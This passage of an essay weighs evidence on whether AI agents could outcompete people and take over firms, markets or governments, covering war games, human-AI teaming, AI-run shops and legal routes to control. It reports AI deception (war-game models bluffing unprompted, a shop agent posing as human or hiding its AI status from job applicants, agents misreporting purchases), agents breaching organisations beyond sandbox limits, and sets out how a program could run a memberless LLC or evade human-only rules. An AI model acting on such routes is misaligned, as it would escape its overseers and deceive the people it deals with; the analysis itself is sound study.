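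In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) worked with a European startup accelerator, a programme that gives new companies money and advice. They randomly selected five accepted and five rejected business plans from the usable applications and had GPT-3.5 write its own version of each. Investors showed at least as much interest in the AI's plans as in those of entrepreneurs the accelerator had admitted. In a separate study of a startup competition, a language model's ratings of business plans correlated positively with those of experienced investors.

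GPT-3.5 was already an old model in 2024, so it is impressive that its plans held up at all. But there were only ten plans, and nobody carried them out. Investors reject many ideas that later succeed and fund many that fail, so a correlation with their opinions is only weak evidence of good strategy. Such plans are hard to judge before the results are in, as Barak and Edelman argued about long-term goals. An AI trained on thousands of business plans might be particularly good at writing one that looks right.

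### War games

War games test strategy under threat, where mistakes can't be undone. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading language models play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. The models showed several skills a strategist needs. They announced intentions they did not plan to carry out, though nobody had told them to deceive. They also reasoned about what their opponents believed and how well they themselves could judge the situation.

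But the judgement of Payne's models was alarming. They were willing to use nuclear weapons, and they responded to threats more often by escalating than by complying. No model chose to give in or withdraw, though some reduced the level of violence. In Wei Dai's button game, the player who minds mutual destruction more does best to surrender, so the other wins without a fight. Payne's models behaved more like two players who both refuse to surrender. An opponent who knew this could not safely bluff them, but they would be terrible partners in a real crisis.

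It is unclear how much of this would carry over to an actual war. The models had only the information the simulation provided, no lives were at stake, and the models may have been imitating the many stories in which such crises end badly. They also played against other models, so the games do not show whether a human leader would have outplayed them.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared teams of national security experts with teams simulated by language models in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups made broadly similar choices but differed on particular actions. Because the exercise had no winner, it could not show whether the models were better than the experts.

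### From separate skills to a long contest

Hardly any of these tests include the best groups of humans, benwr's standard of comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues matched the AI against one persuader at a time, though a real campaign has researchers, pollsters and people who know the local candidates. The Metaculus professionals competed as a team only in that Metaculus took the median of their forecasts. Taking a median doesn't divide work among people, as a general staff does when one officer checks a report while another looks for a different route.

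Forecasting also requires less sustained effort than taking over an industry. Many forecasting questions take months to resolve, but a forecaster can answer one in an afternoon and then forget about it. An agent trying to take over an industry would have to remember why it made each alliance, notice when the reason no longer applied, and keep enough money in hand to change course. The simulated months of running a vending machine come closest to this, but nobody was trying to drive the agent out of business.

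Human opponents who adapt are also rare in these experiments. Cicero faced them, but in the negotiation competition, Payne's war games and the Cournot market, the opponents were other AI systems or simple programs. In the office and forecasting tests, nobody was trying to exploit the AI's weaknesses, as a hostile opponent would. For example, someone who had read *OSWorld 2.0* might send an AI agent a series of small changes in the middle of a deal and wait for it to miss one.

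Strength in one skill may not make up for weakness in another. A persuasive agent with poor memory could win over three investors and promise each of them control of the company. Hiring an assistant to keep the records may not solve this, because delegation requires some of the skills that agents lack. The agent has to notice when the assistant's work is wrong, ask when something is unclear, and pass on news that changes the task. Failures to do these things were among the most common in the office tests.

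On the other hand, the tests may make AI look weaker than it is. Several used models that newer ones have since overtaken, and the bots' rapid progress against professional forecasters shows how quickly such results go out of date. Fixed test formats also give an agent few chances to use its most obvious advantages, such as running in many copies and working all night.

The researchers made the tests easier in one respect by supplying what an agent would otherwise have to obtain for itself, and using better models would not change that. OSWorld's agents already had bank and email accounts, Hackenburg's AI had a participant waiting to talk to it, and the models in the Cournot market started out owning a firm.

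## Experiments on people who work with AI

Several of the writers discussed above hope that people equipped with AI can match any AI agent. Human skill can keep people ahead only if people with AI do better than AI alone. If the two do equally well, any lead people have must come from what they own. Each decision people keep for themselves puts them at a disadvantage if they do worse with AI than AI does alone.

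### Chess with a computer's help

Chess has the longest record of people and computers working together. In the late 1990s, Garry Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which both players consult a chess program during the game. In 2005, the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers.

Two American amateurs with club-level ratings won the PAL-CSS Freestyle chess tournament, using three computers to beat teams of strong grandmasters, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reports that two versions of Hydra, a chess supercomputer, also entered and both went out in the main tournament. Some observers had expected Hydra to reach the final because it had far better hardware than anyone else. Kasparov thought the amateurs won because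 they were good at getting their computers to look deeply into positions. In a passage quoted in Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*, he concluded that weak players with a good way of working could beat a strong computer.

Seven more tournaments were held by 2008, so the evidence doesn't rest on a single result that could have been a fluke. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances from these events with about as many by engines playing alone in the same years, using a later engine, Stockfish 4, to judge the moves. Human-computer teams produced 42 of the 50 performances that most often matched Stockfish's top-ranked move, compared with 25 for an even split. But they did slightly worse than the engines on the average size of their mistakes, so even in their best years the teams' advantage depended on the measure used.

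There is little later evidence. In 2014, 30 players from freestyle, correspondence and pure computer chess entered a tournament in which they could use any tools they chose. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, called it arguably the strongest computer chess event ever. An English player, Anson Williams, and his helpers won by one point, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). We can't tell from the result how much they owed to their judgement and how much to their hardware. Ozymandias (2019), writing on a forum for this kind of chess, counted only three sponsored tournaments worth mentioning in the previous decade.

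Correspondence chess provides evidence over a longer period. Players have days to consider each move and may use engines. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* how he used to beat opponents by out-researching them. In one game, the engines of the time favoured a line that kept an extra pawn, although the opponent could block the position and draw. Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning endgame too many moves ahead for the engines to detect.

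Engines that use neural networks have since removed most of these opportunities. Edwards won his title with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. His remaining hope was to manoeuvre at length in positions with locked pawns. In one game he spent 37 moves getting a single black pawn to advance, and still drew.

Nobody won a game through play in the next final, which ran from November 2022 to August 2025. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and ten wins, all ten awarded because a former world champion died during the event. Ten players shared the title.

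The finalists had almost three years to find an advantage over one another and did not find one. These draws don't prove that people add nothing, because no engine competes alone in these events and near-perfect chess may be a draw. A player who always enters her engine's move cannot do worse than the engine, so she can do worse only by overriding it with her own ideas. Edwards warned against this in American Chess Magazine (2023), writing that playing his own favourite defence would now risk a loss.

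*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) tracks the same players across ordinary chess, chess with an engine's help, and tournaments where people choose and tune engines that then play by themselves. Once engines took part, skill with engines predicted success and skill at chess no longer did. The two skills were unrelated, or even negatively related. This fits the amateurs' victory in 2005, but the study compares people only with other people, so it doesn't show that an AI agent would need a person. An AI agent might also learn to choose and tune engines itself.

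### What the pooled experiments found

Chess is unusual because engines have been superhuman for so long. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is broader. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and includes only experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

They distinguish human augmentation, where the team does better than the person alone, from human-AI synergy, where the team does better than either the person or the AI alone. Elsewhere in this discussion, "augmentation" means the aid itself rather than this result. Only synergy would give people a lead over an AI agent. The pooled effects below are in Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. A negative number means the team did worse.

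| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---:|
| Team against the person alone | 0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, in tasks that involve choosing among options | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks that involve creating something | 0.19 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | 0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than alone, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. Measured against that standard, combinations gained on creative tasks and lost on decisions. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the creative gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes inspiration with routine filling-in, so the person and the AI can each do part of it.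 In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the AI made a complete decision and the person then made another.

The last two rows matter most for the long run. Teams gained when the person was the better performer and lost when the AI was. If that pattern holds, keeping a person involved will start to hurt performance at about the time when people would most want a lead over AI.

This may not be a general rule. The results varied greatly between experiments, and the AI systems date from before mid-2023. Many participants were crowdworkers or students, while benwr's standard is the best groups of humans. A team of excellent negotiators may still be better than any AI at negotiating, which would put them in the row with the gains. The experiments also left out tasks that neither people nor AI can do alone.

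### Knowing when to overrule the AI

One set of experiments in the meta-analysis shows the mechanism well, because the AI alone was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone.

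If the person and the AI made errors independently, at least one of them would have been right on about 88% of the reviews (1 − 0.27 × 0.45) and 95% of the birds (1 − 0.27 × 0.19). Both teams therefore had plenty of room to improve on the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better than others at telling when to trust themselves.

Suppose, for example, that an AI is right in 80 out of 100 yes-or-no decisions and a manager is right in 70, and that their errors are independent.

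| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Manager right | 56 | 14 |
| Manager wrong | 24 | 6 |

The manager and the AI disagree in 38 cases, and the manager is right in 14 of them. The team's score is the AI's 80, plus the errors she corrects, minus the correct answers she overrules. If she overrules the AI 20 times and is right 12 times, the team scores 84 (80 + 12 − 8). If she is right only 8 times, it scores 76, which is better than the manager alone and worse than the AI alone. The pooled experiments showed the same pattern on average.

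She therefore has to be right more than half the time when she overrules the AI. If she chose at random which disagreements to overrule it on, she would be right in only 37% of them (14 out of 38). She needs some sign that it is wrong, such as a fact about the customer that the AI didn't have.

Knowing when to overrule the AI gets harder as the AI improves. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and the manager is still right 70% of the time. In 1,000 decisions they would disagree 320 times, and she would be right in 35 of those cases, or 11%. Even if she overruled the AI in those 35 cases and no others, the team's accuracy would rise by only 3.5 percentage points. If she remained as confident in her own judgment as before, she could make the team's decisions much worse.

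It is also generous to assume that the manager's errors and the AI's are independent. If they rely on the same reports, they will often make the same mistakes, and she can't correct an error she shares. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that a weaker forecaster whose errors are different can add more to a group than a stronger one who repeats what the group already thinks. According to *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), researchers have mostly compared how accurate people and AI are and paid less attention to whether they make the same mistakes.

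In the meta-analysis, teams did not do significantly better or worse when the AI explained its answers, as the adviser in Barak and Edelman's human-led firm does, or when it stated its confidence. This finding may be out of date, because today's models can answer follow-up questions and most of the older systems could not. But a fluent explanation could also persuade a manager to accept a wrong answer.

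The person and the AI could instead divide the work in advance, each doing the parts they do better. Only three of the 106 experiments tested this. Their average effect was positive (0.22), but with so few results it could easily have been due to chance.

Average accuracy may be the wrong measure in medical diagnosis. Suppose the 8 errors that the manager corrected in the example were missed cancers, and the 12 she introduced were unnecessary follow-up scans. A hospital would probably want her, even though the team's accuracy fell from 80 to 76. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about radiology and bail decisions, where rare errors can do extreme harm. The same applies to strategy, since a company can survive a dozen missed bargains more easily than one ruinous acquisition. But in these cases the person helps only if they are good at catching the most harmful errors.

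### Newer evidence on forecasts and strategy

Most studies of newer models find that AI helps people, but they contain little evidence of synergy. The forecasting survey describes a preregistered study in which people with an AI assistant made more accurate forecasts than people alone, even when the researchers had instructed the assistant to be overconfident. This result doesn't show whether people with the assistant did better than the assistant would have done alone.

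In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), 78 students and other adults made forecasts in teams of three, and 14 of the 26 teams could consult a language model. What people brought to the task predicted their accuracy, but the model's benchmark scores did not. Some participants adopted the model's answer, some used the model to check a guess they had already made, and others reasoned back and forth with it. The paper does not claim that any of these styles caused better forecasts, because people chose their own style and their choice correlated with their ability.

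If ability matters this much, the most promising teams would combine AI with excellent forecasters. Metaculus's professionals and its best bots now perform almost equally well, so neither should reduce the other's accuracy much, and a team of both might beat either alone if their errors differ. But the contest set the two against each other and did not test how well they could forecast together.

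*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft paper by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), tested judgement closer to an investor's. It used 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and whose results nobody yet knew. Language models compared every pair of projects and ranked all 30 by how much they predicted each would raise. So did 346 managers, as a group, and three investors with MBAs, who worked without AI.

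The researchers then measured how well each ranking correlated with the money raised, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74, and the best investor reached 0.45. Given two projects, the model ranked the more successful one higher about 79% of the time, compared with 60% for the investor. Combining their rankings gave 0.67, which was worse than the model alone. Csaszar and colleagues call this an "augmentation trap", in which a firm adds human judgement as a final filter and gets worse decisions.

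The researchers merged two finished rankings by a formula, so they did not test how well someone decides when to overrule an AI. The formula pulls a strong ranking towards a weak one whether or not the weaker judge has noticed something useful. The researchers say that people who worked with a model while forming their judgements might do better. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Kanis and colleagues in which people who used a language model thought about a strategic problem differently but did not necessarily predict better, particularly when short of time.

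Investors care most about finding the few big successes, so Csaszar and colleagues also measured how much money each judge's five favourites raised, as a share of the amount raised by the five most successful projects. The managers as a group scored 85%, about the same as the leading models, while the best investor scored 50%. The managers' overall correlation was only 0.19, apparently because they mostly made mistakes in ordering the mediocre projects. The 30 projects raised between $10 and almost $482,000, so a single pick can change the top-five score a lot.

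None of the founders could respond to the forecasts, and no competitor was trying to mislead the judges. Better forecasts also don't always produce better results. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a study of a bakery business in which AI help made sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste but lowered total sales. A bakery that bakes closer to expected demand throws less away, but it may sell out earlier.

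### From more code to more products

A person who works faster with AI still depends on colleagues and customers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the gain in speed remains despite this dependence. They used data on more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier.

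The developers used three generations of tools. The first completes lines of code as the developer types, the second writes and edits code alongside her, and the third works on an assigned task by itself. Together they raised the number of commits (saved bundles of related changes) by 180%. But the number of projects a developer worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases (finished versions for others to use) rose by only 30%.

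The drop was steepest for the second generation of tools, which raised the number of lines changed by 741%, proposals to merge new code by about 65%, and releases by 20%. Some of the extra lines may be padding, since AI tools tend to write long-winded code, but the gain also fell sharply between proposals and releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with "weak links". Software passes through several stages, and people still do much of the work at the later ones, where they review changes and decide what to publish. The paper estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. An elasticity that low means that more code is a poor substitute for more reviewing. With X for the code, L for the reviewing and equal weights (chosen here for simplicity), the output Y of one stage would be

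Y = (½X⁻³ + ½L⁻³)^(−1/3).

If X and L both start at 1, Y also starts at 1. Doubling the code while the reviewing stays the same raises Y to 1.21. Unlimited code raises it only to 1.26.

The number of new apps grew in most of the four app marketplaces that the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of them. The data can't show whether this is because many of the additional apps were poor or because people take time to find and try new ones.

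The developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have adopted them just as they were getting busier. To check, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a programming tool without AI. Developers who adopted Docker made 23% more commits in the long run, compared with 109% more for the second generation of AI tools, so the AI tools probably caused most of the rise in coding. The effect on releases is smaller and less certain.

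Randomised trials would give stronger evidence, but they are becoming hard to run. A 2025 trial found that AI tools made experienced developers 19% less productive. When METR (2026) ran a new experiment, a growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR thinks this made its estimate of the speedup too low, and that AI probably helps developers more now than it did in 2025. If so, the performance of people without AI is already becoming a poor measure of human capacity, at least in software.

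### An agent that needs other people

An AI agent inside a human organisation would face many of the same limits. The third generation of tools in the GitHub study could write code and propose changes but could not publish a release directly, so it contributed nothing to the 30%. However fast such an agent works, a person with permission must still publish its output. Similarly, if an agent drafted contracts, a director would still have to sign them.

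These delays would not by themselves put people ahead, because people who use AI wait for the same reviewers. An agent's advantage depends on whether it can avoid a human stage that its rivals have to keep. In the formula, the agent would have to do the reviewing too. Doubling X alone raises Y by 21%, while doubling both X and L doubles Y.

Some firms keep human reviewers because AI makes mistakes that only a person would catch. An agent that worked without them would publish those mistakes, as the office agent did when it uploaded a secret key, and could lose customers or be detected. It would need reviewers less if AI became better at checking its own work. Other firms keep reviewers so that a person remains responsible, whether or not she improves the result. A reckless agent that controlled an organisation could drop that kind of review at once and save time that more careful competitors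 would still spend on it.

An agent that wanted to build a large business would still have to wait for customers and suppliers, as a human founder does. Releasing ten times as many apps does not give people more hours to use them, and a supplier may take a month to decide on a contract however quickly the offer arrives. An agent whose plan needed the agreement of only a few people, such as the directors of a single firm, would spend much less time waiting.

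## AI agents in firms, markets and governments, and the rules that keep them out

A business needs other people's permission for much of what it does, such as opening a bank account, renting a shop or selling food. AI agents have begun to do these things outside the laboratory, nearly always in the name of a person or company that has agreed to take responsibility for what they do. Banks, courts and regulators can require a responsible person or company to be named, but it is harder for them to find out whether that person or company, rather than the agent, makes the decisions.

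### Buying, pricing and trading

Agents already deal with strangers on a large scale when they shop. In China's biggest apps, an AI agent can research a product, apply coupons, pay and schedule the delivery, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Singles Day shopping festival puts AI selling power to the test*. A market research firm estimates that chatbot links led to about 5% of purchases on the video app Douyin in October 2026, and to more than 20% of purchases that people think about longer, such as supplements. These figures include people who followed a link and bought the product themselves, so people presumably leave the whole purchase to an agent less often.

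The apps have little reason to keep such agents out, because each agent uses a shopper's account and spends the shopper's money. An agent with its own goals could use the same account until the shopper saw the bill.

Simpler programs have set prices and traded shares for years. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites evidence from German petrol stations, which adopted pricing algorithms in 2017, that such programs can collude in real markets as well as simulated ones. It also says that automated trading probably worsened the "Flash Crash" of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. None of these programs needed legal standing, because the station owners and trading firms already had it.

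AI agents might also be able to make agreements that people can't. Hadfield and Koh discuss agents that read each other's source code before they act. Suppose two firms have agreed to stay out of each other's territory, but each would earn more by breaking the agreement. Each firm hands the decision to a program that keeps the agreement only if the other firm's program is identical to it. Neither firm can gain by switching to a program that cheats, because the other program would detect the change and cheat too. People can't read one another's intentions the way these programs read code, so they rely on contracts and reputations. They could use such programs, but only by letting the programs decide.

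AI agents offer a similar advantage in bargaining. A seller often gets a better price by sending a representative who is less eager to reach a deal than she is. A human representative with exactly the right amount of stubbornness is hard to find, but a developer might be able to choose an AI agent's preferences quite freely. If every seller and buyer uses a stubborn agent, however, the agents may reject deals that would have benefited both sides.

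### Shops run by AI agents

Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, suggested in 2023 that a capable agent should be able to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Anthropic started with a much smaller test in 2025, when it worked with Andon Labs, a start-up whose founders wrote *Vending-Bench*, to put its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment.

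The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. Andon Labs stocked the shelves and, without telling the agent, also acted as the wholesaler. Anthropic reported that Claudius was good at finding suppliers but lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, offered staff a discount although they were nearly all of its customers, and for a time told people to pay into an account that did not exist. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. During parts of two days, it also claimed to be a person and told customers it would deliver their orders in person.

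Claudius did better after Anthropic gave it newer models, a customer database, a web browser and a record of what it had paid for each item. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared and that the business added machines in New York and London. One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to check the cost and delivery time before quoting a price. Anthropic concluded that bureaucracy matters because procedures help an organisation avoid repeating its mistakes. This slightly supports benwr's claim about strategy-stealing, since a checklist is a human institution and the agent benefited from it almost at once.

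A second agent, which designed T-shirts and hats, was a success, but management was harder to copy. A third agent acted as chief executive and was supposed to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Copies of one model can divide up a firm's work, but they may be poor at catching mistakes they share.

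Claudius had become fairly good at honest trade but was still easy to cheat. Anthropic's staff enjoyed tricking it, so the trial included human opponents who adapt, which most experiments on AI agents lack. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Claudius and its chief executive were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for less than the minimum wage, and announced that an employee had been elected chief executive after someone misled it about a vote. Wall Street Journal reporters later talked it into giving away its entire inventory (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026).

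In a 2026 test with more mixed results, about 25 journalists at Fortune magazine asked another Andon Labs agent to buy supplies for a conference. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the agent rejected a forged letter authorising a purchase and naming senior staff. But it lost track of several orders when dozens of requests came in at once, recorded some items as bought when they were not, and ordered everything the night before the event.

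Andon Labs also opened a real shop. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a company credit card to an agent called Luna, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna runs on Claude. In an interview with Sherwood News, it listed the software it uses as Stripe for payments, Square for the checkout, Gusto for staff administration and Andon Labs' own systems. An agent's description of its own software is weak evidence, but many small businesses use Stripe, Square and Gusto.

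Luna has lost a lot of money and is far from Suleyman's million, though reports differ on the size of the loss. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, relaying a New York Times report, put it at $62,000 after four months. A month later, a reporter for the news site SFGate, quoted on Slashdot, wrote that $60,000 of the original money remained, which would mean a loss of $40,000. The two figures may include different costs, or someone may have confused the amount lost with the amount left.

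Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona, isn't doing well either. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the AI model alone costs at least as much as the café's revenue.

Yet Mona satisfied the officials. It filed the paperwork for Sweden's food licensing and tax registration, according to Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026), and Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg that the café had passed a labour inspection. Officials have little reason to refuse a complete form from a registered business, whereas customers can stay away for any reason.

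Many of Luna's mistakes resemble those that agents made in long office tasks. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna lost the staff schedule the day after the shop opened and had to email everyone to ask who could come in. Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then put 999 of them up for sale. Two visitors needed about two weeks of emails to buy two mugs, which arrived broken.

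These trials are better evidence of how agents fail than of how profitable they could be. No human manager ran a similar shop on the same street with the same budget, and plenty of new shops lose money. Andon Labs never expected this shop to make a profit. The company benefits from the publicity whether or not the shop makes one, and it now offers a product called Pion for running companies with AI agents. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing. Petersson has an interest in claiming that people could hardly do better than AI at running a vending machine. The claim may be true, but it concerns the simplest business his company has tried.

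### Whose name is on the lease

Andon Labs, not Luna, rents the shop and employs its staff. A customer who slipped on the floor would sue Andon Labs, much as he would sue any shopkeeper who used bad software to plan the cleaning.

An agent without such a sponsor would be in a difficult position, because AI agents have no system of legal identity like the one firms use. Hadfield and Koh point out that people rarely notice how much they depend on legal identity. A firm must register with a state before it can sue or be sued in that state's courts, and few strangers would sign a contract with a firm they could not take to court. Hadfield and Koh consider two ways to create a similar system for AI agents.

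The law could require every agent to be registered to a person or company that is liable for whatever it does. But courts seldom hold people responsible for acts they could not foresee or prevent, and an employer is usually liable only for acts within the authority it gave. If an owner tells an agent to make a million dollars and the agent does so by fraud, it is unclear whether the fraud was within its authority. Legislators would probably have to write new liability rules.

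The other way is to treat an agent as a legal person, as the law already treats a corporation. The agent could then sue and be sued in its own name, and it would need assets that a court could seize. Some American states have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also have barred AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors.

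Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, had already argued in articles from 2014 and 2015 that software might not need personhood of its own. A limited liability company (LLC) is a legal person that can own property and make contracts, and its members are free to write most of its internal rules. Bayern's method has four steps:

1. A person founds an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
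3. She transfers money and the program to the company.
4. She resigns, which leaves a company with no members and an agreement that is still in force.

The program would control a company that owned property, although the program itself would legally own nothing. Through the company, it could rent a server, hire a lawyer or buy another company.

The main legal objection is that the model LLC statute, which many American states have adopted, dissolves a company after 90 days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can override. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written on the regulation of AI, disputed that reading and doubted that courts would accept a company without members. No court has settled the question, and because legislators wrote these laws for human owners, a judge could reasonably refuse to read them as letting software run a company on its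 own.

Another, practical objection is that banks usually want to know who controls a company before opening an account, and may turn away a company that names nobody. If so, the program would lose more than it gained by taking the fourth step.

The fourth step is unnecessary if the founder is willing to remain the only member and sign whatever the program recommends. Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, argued in 2018 that people could put algorithms in control of ordinary companies, and that states would find this hard to prevent because they compete with one another for company registrations. Laws that deny personhood to AI do little to prevent such an arrangement, since the company is the legal person and a human owns it.

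The agent would still depend on the owner, who could change her mind, die, go bankrupt or sell the company. The law would also favor her in any dispute with the agent. Cortés's rule through a captive emperor was precarious for much the same reason.

A sponsor also cannot give an agent a good reputation immediately. Hadfield and Koh explain that records of past behaviour help strangers cooperate, because future partners can punish whoever cheats. But without a secure record-keeping system, an AI agent might be able to erase or falsify its record. Suppliers who cannot tell honest agents from dishonest ones may then ask even honest ones to pay in advance.

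### Hiring people, and dismissing them

An AI agent can pay people to do physical work. Luna advertised jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone, and offered some of them work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes, according to The Next Web. It did not always mention that it was an AI unless the applicant asked. Luna said this was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because it might put off good candidates. It also commissioned a mural, but when it looked for someone to paint the shopfront, it chose a painter in Afghanistan.

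RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, advertises people whom AI agents can book for errands and other physical tasks. Many sign-ups would show that people are willing to work for agents, but not that agents have much work for them. A Wired reporter who offered his services there found agents hiring people to promote AI start-ups. Luna's few employees are better evidence of real use because they unlock a physical shop and earn wages, although Andon Labs pays those wages.

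Those employees do more than physical work. Entrepreneur reports that Kaia Rivera told The New York Times she has to "boss the boss" because Luna forgets things. In an IEEE Spectrum article quoted by Slashdot, another clerk, Felix Carson, said it was almost as if he ran the shop and the AI had a checklist. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions when following them would leave the shop unattended.

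Hired people can make up for an agent's weak memory and poor vision, which makes indirect access more valuable than it looks, but they can also take advantage of the agent. Luna approved every request for time off, including some that forced the shop to close, and responded to 27 late arrivals by reassuring the employees. One employee went out to buy snacks on the company card after Luna had withdrawn permission. An agent with a secret plan would need much better control over its staff than Luna had.

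That employee became the first person to lose a job on Luna's recommendation, after arriving late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had given warnings and arranged extra training, but it had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Barmann thought the company had more or less led the agent to its decision.

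In 2026, California banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. Such a rule may not have changed anything in Luna's case, since people did review the dismissal. A human reviewer protects the employee only if she looks at the evidence herself and sometimes disagrees with the AI. If she approves every recommendation within a minute, the AI is in effect making the decision, even though the employer can say a person made it.

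Some managers had begun to consult AI about dismissals before anyone required or stopped them. Fortune (2025) reported that few companies had given managers coherent training or guidelines for this, and that Colorado had already passed a law to limit how AI could affect employees. These managers involved AI willingly, without an agent having to recruit them.

### Research laboratories

AI companies have given agents more responsibility than most other employers have. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work Claude led. Because Anthropic reported the figure itself and used its own models to rate the work, outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise comes from better models, from staff becoming more willing to delegate, or from the way the models rated the work.

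Even if the figure is somewhat too high, it is not surprising that agents have got further in research than in shops. A research agent works mostly with code and data, its colleagues are eager to use it, and it does not depend on walk-in customers. Anthropic can also let it use a computer without asking a bank or a licensing office. But an agent that leads a project still does not control the laboratory, because it does not own the computers and its supervisors can end the project.

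Agents that can use ordinary human tools and coordinate with other agents also do not always stay within the limits their developers set. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test, and METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined in after exchanging messages and files. Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

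### Governments and armed forces

Because governments can bind people who never agreed to their decisions, the law usually makes an official responsible for each decision. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement, but the decree made Rama himself responsible for it. Diella may be useful for comparing bids, but legally it is a tool the prime minister uses rather than a member of his cabinet.

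The strictest rules on AI agents concern the use of force. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The American nuclear policy review of 2022 had already committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for such decisions. Both commitments are statements of policy, and neither country has agreed to let the other inspect its command system. But leaders have a reason to honor them, since few would want to share the power to use nuclear weapons with a general, let alone an AI system.

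The rules for other weapons are looser. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, updated in 2023, requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, so a commander could decide to defend a ship against missiles and let the system choose which missile to hit first. What counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation, so the amount of human control can shrink without the directive changing.

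All of these rules govern who makes decisions, but they cover who gives advice much less. A president who has ten minutes to respond to a warning of attack must rely on a summary that someone else wrote. If an AI system wrote that summary, it could influence the decision even though a human made it, as the rule requires. One reason to take this seriously is that the models in Kenneth Payne's simulated crises tended to escalate in response to threats.

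A human-only rule is still an obstacle to an agent that wants military power for itself. The agent can't hold a command, and officers have sworn to obey someone else. Getting around the rule would be much harder than finding someone to sign a lease, because the agent would need to deceive or recruit people who know they are targets for foreign spies and who work under procedures that often require two people to agree.

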